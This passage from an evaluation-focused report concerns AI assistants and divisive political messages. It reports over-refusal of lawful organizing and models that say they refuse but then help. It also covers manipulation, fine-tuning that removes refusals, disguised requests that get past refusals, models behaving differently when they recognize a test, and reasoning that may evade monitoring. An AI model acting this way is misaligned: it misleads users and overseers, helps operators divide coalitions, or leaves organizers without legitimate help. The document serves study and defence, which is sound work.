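ChatGPT already does something similar for a few dangers. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that a model writes about worrying earlier conversations. ChatGPT keeps these notes for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious safety concern. In tests on GPT-5.5 Instant, safe responses improved by 52 per cent in cases about harming others and by 39 per cent in cases about suicide and self-harm. The notes scored 4.34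 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained mistakes. OpenAI may extend the method to biology and cybersecurity. It does not mention influence operations, so this method too is untested for divisive messages.

AI companies also monitor accounts. Anthropic uses automated classifiers to look for violations of its rules and has a team that investigates coordinated abuse. OpenAI (2025) says it looks for "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions". The Kenyan operator's requests for posts in batches of 50 formed such a pattern. AI companies can also act earlier than social media platforms, which see only the finished posts. In September 2026 the Florida radio station WDBO quoted Anthropic as saying, "we may see it on Claude while the operation is still being built."

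The results of monitoring can affect which requests the model refuses. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra refuses a wider range of cybersecurity requests from accounts that the company considers high-risk. An assistant could similarly stop writing first-person political posts for an account that had asked for fake profiles, while still writing them for everyone else, though this use is untested.

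A monitor would also flag many innocent people. In the earlier example of an analyst looking for a coalition's weak points, five in 1,000 people who asked wanted to do harm. Suppose a monitor flags 90 per cent of those people and only 2 per cent of the rest. Among 100,000 such users, it would flag 450 who meant harm and 1,990 who did not. A flag should therefore lead to human review, not an automatic ban. Many of the innocent people would be organizers, journalists and researchers, and a list of them would be valuable to a government that wanted to suppress a movement, which is a good reason to keep few notes and delete them quickly.

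No company sees everything an operator does. OpenAI reports that operators may use different models for different parts of their work, so an operator could get the summary from one company, the short story from another and the final edit from a third. When Anthropic disrupts an operation, it shares what it learned with industry partners where it thinks this is appropriate, which may help another company recognize the part of the campaign that used its models.

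### Training a model to persuade

Operators can train a model themselves if it is open-weight, meaning its developer has released it for anyone to download and modify. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, October 2026) shows how further training can change both a model's willingness to persuade and its skill at it.

The researchers began with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, in a version already altered to refuse less often. It still refused an instruction to make text more persuasive, but it complied after they trained it on web pages about conspiracy theories. At this stage, they instructed the model to be "helpful, truthful and honest" and did not ask it to break any rules.

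Next they trained it to imitate a collection of persuasive arguments. In a final stage, called preference optimization, they showed it pairs of arguments for the same claim and trained it to favour the one that had changed readers' minds more. They kept a copy of the model from each stage and tested all three on 835 Americans, alongside GPT-4 and a neutral text. Each participant read about ten political questions, such as whether Washington, DC should become a state, and rated their agreement before and after each text. All the models' texts were personalized.

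| Source of the texts | Average change in agreement |
|---|---|
| Neutral text | 0.056 |
| Model trained on conspiracy pages | 0.103 |
| The same model, then trained on persuasive arguments | 0.178 |
| The same model, then trained on preferences | 0.185 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 |

Training on persuasive arguments increased the effect by 73 per cent, or 0.30 standard deviations, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Preference training added almost nothing, perhaps because it reused the same arguments.

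It is odd that GPT-4 did no better than a neutral text, since it had instructions to persuade and information about each reader. Its arguments clearly changed opinions in the earlier experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts. One follow-up analysis also conflicts with the table. Among people with middling initial opinions, it puts GPT-4 ahead of the neutral text by 0.127 points, although the two averages are almost the same. The researchers did not register their plan in advance, and they measured opinions immediately after each text. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also found that training could make models more persuasive, so the gain from persuasive arguments is plausible, but its size needs confirming.

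The change in willingness matters more for divisive messages. A developer may spend months teaching a model to refuse to write forged letters, and a user who downloads it can undo much of that work with a collection of web pages. Dalmiere and colleagues did not test how easily their model would write such letters. An operator who runs such a model privately also has no account for a company to monitor.

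## Testing whether the refusals work

Companies can at least test the models they still control. None of the tests below deals specifically with messages meant to split a coalition, but several cover related requests, such as for election misinformation, manipulation or help suppressing protest.

### Anthropic's election tests

In April 2026 Anthropic reported testing Claude on 600 requests about elections. Half were harmful, such as requests for misinformation, and half were legitimate, such as requests for campaign material. The legitimate half matters because a model could avoid every harmful answer by refusing everything. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600 requests, and Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8 per cent, or all but one.

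Both models did worse in multi-turn tests, where a simulated user used the step-by-step tactics of an influence operation over several messages. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94 per cent of the time, and Sonnet 4.6 did so 90 per cent of the time.

Anthropic also tested whether models could plan and run a whole campaign without human prompting. According to *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a summary of the design, the model uses the tools of a simulated social media platform, where moderation and hostile users get in its way. In one of the two scenarios, it is told to run a fake grassroots campaign to keep people from voting. With their usual training and safeguards, Anthropic's latest models refused nearly every task. When Anthropic removed the safeguards to test the models' capabilities, only Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview completed more than half of the tasks.

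Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that by September, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range for the company's "Tier 2" threshold for harmful manipulation on this test. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test now appears too easy and its targets are simulated people. Still, if models can now do most of this work, refusals matter more than they did when the models would have failed anyway.

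Newer models are not always better at refusing. In July 2026 Anthropic introduced a set of multi-turn election tests, on which Opus 5 produced fewer failed and borderline answers than Opus 4.8. But Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests, across all subjects, somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. It did better with the safety instructions Anthropic uses on its own website, so a business that builds a product on the model without them may get a less careful assistant.

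### What a perfect score allows

Opus 4.7 made no mistakes on 300 harmful requests, but its true failure rate could still be about 1 per cent. A model that fails 1 per cent of the time would handle 300 requests without a failure about 5 per cent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). To rule out a failure rate of 0.1 per cent with the same confidence, Anthropic would need about 3,000 requests without a mistake. These estimates hold only if the 300 requests are a random sample of the ones that matter, and the sample may include few or no requests for forged letters between allies.

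Even a low failure rate can give a persistent operator a substantial chance of success. If every failure in the multi-turn tests gave the operator what they wanted, and attempts are independent, a 6 per cent failure rate means that an operator who tries ten times has a 46 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.94¹⁰). At Sonnet 4.6's rate of 10 per cent, the chance is 65 per cent.

Real attempts are unlikely to be independent. If a model always fails in the same 6 per cent of scenarios and never in the others, an operator gains nothing by repeating a refused request. But an operator who learns from each refusal, as those in Malaysia did, could do better than 46 per cent.

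Anthropic does not say how many multi-turn conversations it ran. If it ran 100 with each model, the true rate for Opus 4.7 could be from about 87 to 98 per cent, and chance alone would produce a four-point gap between two equally good models roughly 30 per cent of the time.

### Manipulation and persuasion

The same problem affects *SpecEval*, which found that GPT-4.1 was worse at avoiding political manipulation than at following OpenAI's rules in general. The researchers had a model write test requests for each of 46 statements in the Model Spec and kept 20 per statement. If a model follows a statement in 15 of 20 answers, its true compliance rate could be anywhere from 51 to 91 per cent.

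*SpecEval* also used models to judge the answers, and these judges sometimes applied a rule too literally. One OpenAI rule limited the assistant to generic advice in an emergency, so the judges marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR. A judge applying OpenAI's rule on political manipulation might similarly fail an assistant for helping a union write to porters.

Many models that refuse to help with a crime will try to persuade someone else to commit it. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm et al., 2025) introduced the Attempt to Persuade Eval to measure this. The researchers wrote 600 statements, 100 in each of six categories ranging from harmless opinions to terrorism and other serious crimes. One model played a user who disagreed with a statement, the model being tested was instructed to change the user's mind, and a third model judged whether it had tried. Because the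 researchers counted attempts rather than changed minds, they didn't need to expose real people to the arguments.

In the 2025 results, even the most cautious of the leading models attempted persuasion on about a quarter of the clearly harmful statements. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that the rate was close to zero for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, up from 35 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro's rate fell from about 90 to 25 per cent when the researchers set it to reason for longer, so a score may apply only to the settings used in the test.

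In the test, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 still argued for conspiracy theories at least 80 per cent of the time. This is worrying for a coalition because accusing a partner of making a secret deal is a small conspiracy theory. But the test counts any attempt to persuade, so a dockworker's honest argument and a forged one would be scored the same way.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind study of manipulation with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Some discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, while others read one-sided information cards. The model always had a hidden goal. The researchers told it to use manipulative tactics in one version and not to deceive anyone in the other.

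In the conversations about policy, 30.3 per cent of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when it had instructions to use such tactics, compared with 8.8 per cent when it did not. "Othering and maligning", the tactic closest to blaming an ally, was among the most common. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how often participants changed their beliefs or agreed to sign a petition, although both worked better than the cards. Counting manipulative replies is therefore a poor way to predict their effect. Results in India differed from those in the other two countries on nearly every measure, which is a reason to test in more than one country.

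Average scores can hide the answers that an operator would look for. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 public safety tests, rewording each item in several ways and placing it in a simulated work setting. When they counted only a model's worst answer to each item, scores dropped by 14 to 37 points. Harmful manipulation was the lowest-scoring of four risk categories for seven of the nine developers.

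Part of the drop may come from the rewording itself. A human reviewer judged that 83 per cent of a sample of the reworded versions preserved the original harm. The share was lowest for manipulation, which makes sense because a small change in wording can turn a forged complaint into an honest one.

### Requests to suppress dissent

In *The Dictatorship Eval*, Hall tested five models in March 2026 on 138 scenarios in which a government or company tries to gain undue control over people. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request. For example, GPT-5.4 refused to build a system that would disrupt protests and use facial recognition to identify their organizers. Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most direct requests, Grok 4 complied with half, and DeepSeek V3.2 complied with nearly 80 per cent. DeepSeek designed a scheme that scored citizens and punished them for joining unauthorized protests.

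Claude and GPT-5.4 also resisted all the multi-turn versions. But when Hall disguised the requests, all five models complied with nearly all of them. A perfect score on direct requests is therefore weak evidence that a model will refuse operators who hide their purpose, as several of those Anthropic caught did.

Hussain (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, found that ChatGPT gave substantial help with 33 of 55 direct requests about surveillance. Requests designed to get round its refusals did somewhat better. These figures do not show how often ChatGPT helps with surveillance in general, because Hussain chose the requests to produce a wide range of answers, and some could have been ordinary technical tasks. The more useful finding, which came from reading every answer by hand, was that ChatGPT sometimes said it was refusing and then gave detailed instructions or working code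 anyway.

Few tests have examined whether a model takes the sender's power into account. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on 576 requests from people who wanted to gain power or reduce someone else's. On average, the models refused 3.1 per cent of requests to gain power at nobody's expense, 14.5 per cent of requests to weaken someone else, and 23.6 per cent of requests to take power from someone else. For that last kind, refusals rose from 13.8 per cent when the target was one person to 41.3 per cent when it was a whole society.

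The sender's existing power made much less difference. The models refused dominant users slightly more often than newcomers across all three kinds of request combined, but the difference was not detectable within any one kind. Treating a landlord and a tenant alike may be right when both want help with facts, but wrong when one of them wants to add a threat. *PowerBench* cannot distinguish these cases, because its requests leave out how the user means to gain power. For the same reason, a high refusal rate on this test is not necessarily good, because someone who asks for help replacing an incumbent councillor also wants to take power from another person.

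### Refusing the organizers

An assistant can also weaken collective action by refusing to help the people who organize it. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote 216 requests about lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the place names and the word for the government. The table shows how often models refused in English.

| Where the activity takes place | Four Chinese models | Four American models |
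|---|---|---|
| China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| A foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| An invented place | 28.5% | 0.3% |

Kimi, one of the Chinese models, explained how to organize a petition in a Canadian city but refused to do so for a Chinese city. The American models were also more cautious about China, but the difference was much smaller. Their caution might reflect concern for the user's safety, but it can still leave an organizer without help.

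The Chinese models refused 59.7 per cent of requests that involved organizing other people and 32.6 per cent of those that only expressed an opinion. They refused more than half of the requests to organize in support of the government. King and colleagues found a similar pattern among Chinese censors, who deleted posts that might bring people together whether the posts supported or opposed the government. But the models were less selective than the censors, and refused 42 per cent of requests that criticized the government without involving any organizing.

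When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, 23 per cent of the political answers avoided the request without explicitly refusing it, for instance by directing the user to official channels, compared with 2 per cent in English. A test that counted only explicit refusals would have made the models look more helpful in Chinese than they were. The models that refused most often were also not the hardest to bypass.

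The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, found a similar pattern in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026). Ten commercial models refused 14 per cent of requests for material criticizing governments and leaders in places where such criticism is permitted, and 34 per cent where it is restricted.

Standard tests of over-refusal may miss some of these cases because they mostly use requests that sound harmful but are safe. *Blind Refusal* (2026) instead looks at users who do want to break a rule, but the rule is unjust or the authority had no right to make it, as when an organizer wants to hold a meeting despite an illegitimate ban. A Philosophy of Computing blog post about the research, also titled *Blind Refusal*, compares it with Hall's results: models tend to carry out authoritarian instructions and are also reluctant to help people resist them.

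### A test for divisive messages

A test of divisive messages should include requests that deserve refusal and requests that deserve help, and the two kinds should look as similar as possible. Matched pairs are the best way to do this. The following proposed design, which nobody has tried, varies four features.

| Feature | First version | Second version | Should the answer change? |
|---|---|---|---|
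| Sender | A union | An employers' association | No, unless the message contains a threat |
| Cause | A left-wing coalition | A right-wing coalition | No |
| Disclosure | Signed by the real sender | Signed by an invented member | Yes |
| Truth | The user supplies evidence | The user admits making up the claim | Yes |

The left-wing coalition might pair climate campaigners with a steelworkers' union, and the right-wing one might pair farmers with campaigners for lower taxes. Combining the four features gives 16 versions of each scenario, so 40 scenarios would give 640 requests. Only the versions that are both signed and true are legitimate, so 160 requests are legitimate and 480 are harmful. To even out the two groups, the researchers should add 320 legitimate requests that sound suspicious, such as a journalist's question about where a coalition is likely to split, or a novelist's request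 for a scene about a forged letter.

The tests would also need mixed requests, to check for partial compliance. For example, a user might ask for both a summary of a coalition's public disagreements and a list of the members who are easiest to frighten.

A model that refuses one version of a harmful scenario will often refuse the others too, so the number of scenarios matters more than the number of versions. If a model refused all 480 harmful requests and each were independent evidence, its failure rate would probably be below 0.6 per cent. But in the worst case, the 480 requests provide no more evidence than 40 would, and the failure rate could be as high as 7 per cent.

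The researchers should translate every request and report each language separately. Martorell and colleagues found that models refused much more often in some languages than in others. Those languages varied from model to model, so the differences largely cancelled out in the average across models. But a Swahili-speaking organizer who uses one model isn't helped by another model's opposite bias.

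In the multi-turn part, a simulated user would spend about ten messages pursuing a plan, such as turning a short story about a weary dockworker into a forged post. Each plan needs a harmless counterpart, in which a novelist starts with the same questions but goes on with the novel. Graders should judge the conversation as a whole. They should also record the message at which the model first gave harmful help, since a model that first helps at the tenth message makes an operator do more work than one that helps at the second.

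Some of these conversations should involve people instead of simulated users. When Akbulut and colleagues generated artificial conversations, Gemini used manipulative tactics more often than it did with real participants.

### A small example

Suppose a pilot test has ten scenarios, each with a left-wing and a right-wing version. In each version, the model receives one harmful request, for a post from an invented member, and one legitimate request, for a post that the user will sign. The researchers add ten mixed requests to these 40 and get the following invented results.

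| Result | Left-wing coalition | Right-wing coalition | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped with a harmful request | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 3 of 20 |
| Refused a legitimate request | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 20 |
| Did only the acceptable part of a mixed request | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 7 of 10 |

The model scores 15 per cent for harmful help, 20 per cent for over-refusal and 70 per cent for partial compliance. Combining the first two would give 33 correct answers out of 40, or 82.5 per cent, but that figure would depend heavily on the mix of harmful and legitimate requests. A model that refused everything would score 50 per cent on this test, and 90 per cent on a test with nine harmful requests for every legitimate one.

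To measure even-handedness, the researchers can use the method from *PowerBench*. They compare the left-wing and right-wing versions of each legitimate request and ignore pairs where the model gave the same answer to both. Suppose the four refusals came from four different scenarios, and the model refused only the right-wing version in three and only the left-wing version in the fourth. The score is (3 − 1) / (3 + 1), or 0.5, on a scale where 0 means no bias and 1 means every difference goes against the right.

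Four differences are far too few to show that the model is biased, even with a score as high as 0.5. An unbiased model would still produce a split of three to one or worse 62.5 per cent of the time. A larger test with 30 refusals on one side and 10 on the other would also give a score of 0.5, but chance would produce a split at least that uneven only about 0.2 per cent of the time. The other scores are uncertain too. After three failures in 20 requests, the true rate of harmful help could be anywhere from 3 to 38 per cent.

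Counting refusals would miss a model that writes a strong letter for one side and a weak one for the other. In Anthropic's test of even-handedness, a model scores badly if it defends one position at length and gives the opposing one a single sentence. Graders could compare letters for two movements in the same way, with the movements' names removed. They should also compare letters for different wings of one movement, such as moderates and radicals.

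### Who should grade

Most of these tests use a language model as the grader, because people cannot read hundreds of thousands of answers. There is fairly good evidence that this works when the question is simple. In *PowerBench*, graders had to decide whether the model had refused, and the language model agreed with the majority of human reviewers on 88 per cent of 60 answers. The reviewers agreed with one another only moderately, with a kappa of 0.62, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

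Deciding whether a letter is deceptive is harder than deciding whether it is a refusal, and small grading errors matter a lot when failures are rare. Suppose a model gives harmful help in 2 per cent of cases. A grader that catches 80 per cent of these failures but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the good answers would report a failure rate of 6.5 per cent, and three-quarters of the failures it reported would actually be good answers. Human reviewers should therefore check every reported failure, along with a random sample of the apparent successes.

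A company should not use its own model as the only grader, because the grader may share the blind spots of the model being tested. Graders from different developers help, but they have their own problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the two graders Emmerson and colleagues used, refused to score 12 of the sampled answers.

The human graders should include people with opposing politics, and some who have organized a strike or a campaign. An organizer may recognize that a mild sentence about "some people's real priorities" would start an argument among members, while a general reviewer sees nothing wrong. The company can supply the models and pay for the work, but an independent group should choose the requests, keep some secret, and publish the results.

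### Models that recognize a test

A model might refuse to write a forged letter in a test but write it for a real user. The test requests may have been in its training data, which is why Emmerson and colleagues left requests with the original wording of public tests out of their final scores. The model could also detect signs that a request is artificial, such as an unnamed town, two clear-cut factions and an operator who says that the claim is false.

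To check whether a model refuses more often when it recognizes a test, researchers can write each request twice, once in the usual style of a test and once with the typos, irrelevant details and half-finished thoughts of a real conversation. If the model refuses 98 per cent of the first kind and 85 per cent of the second, it may be recognizing the test, or the extra detail may be distracting it. To help separate these explanations, researchers can add the same amount of detail to both versions but leave obvious signs of a test in only one.

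Another method, which is becoming less reliable, is to read the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among its best models at controlling what appears in its reasoning, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. A model can also recognize a test without mentioning it.

The best comparison is with a random sample of real requests for political messages. A company could remove personal details from the sample and have graders apply the same standards as in the test. If the model gives harmful help much more often in real conversations than on similar test requests, the test score overstates how well the refusals work. The sample would have to be large, because such requests are rare. Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024) reports that election-related activity made up less than 0.5 per cent of Claude's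 use that year, rising to just over 1 per cent shortly before the American election. In the week of that election, about two-thirds of election-related conversations asked for analysis or explanation.

### From refusals to harm

A refusal prevents harm only if the user would otherwise have sent the message, cannot easily get it elsewhere, and the message would have had some effect. Suppose a company receives 1,000 requests for forged letters a month and raises its refusal rate from 90 to 99 per cent, so that it writes 90 fewer letters. If four in five of the refused users turn to another model or write the letter themselves, only 18 fewer letters reach anyone. If one letter in 20 damages trust between two partners, the higher refusal rate prevents about one such case a month.

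All of these figures are invented, and testing the model could give us real numbers only for the refusal rates. The share of letters that damage trust is especially uncertain, since nobody has measured how often a forged letter divides two allies. The calculation also leaves out the harm from over-refusal. If the stricter model refuses 200 organizers a month who wanted help with honest letters, it may do more damage to collective action than it prevents.

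When Anthropic or OpenAI introduces a stricter refusal, it could partly test the effect by applying the change to a random half of accounts first and comparing what the two groups do next. If refused users stop asking, the refusal may have discouraged them, but if they reword the request until it works, it has only delayed them. The test would not show what users do after they switch to another company's model.

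To find out whether fewer forged messages arrive, researchers would have to ask the people who might receive them. Unions, tenants' associations and campaign groups could collect suspicious messages about partner organizations that their members receive before and after a company changes its model. The number collected might rise only because members had learned to look for such messages, so the groups would need to start collecting well before the change.
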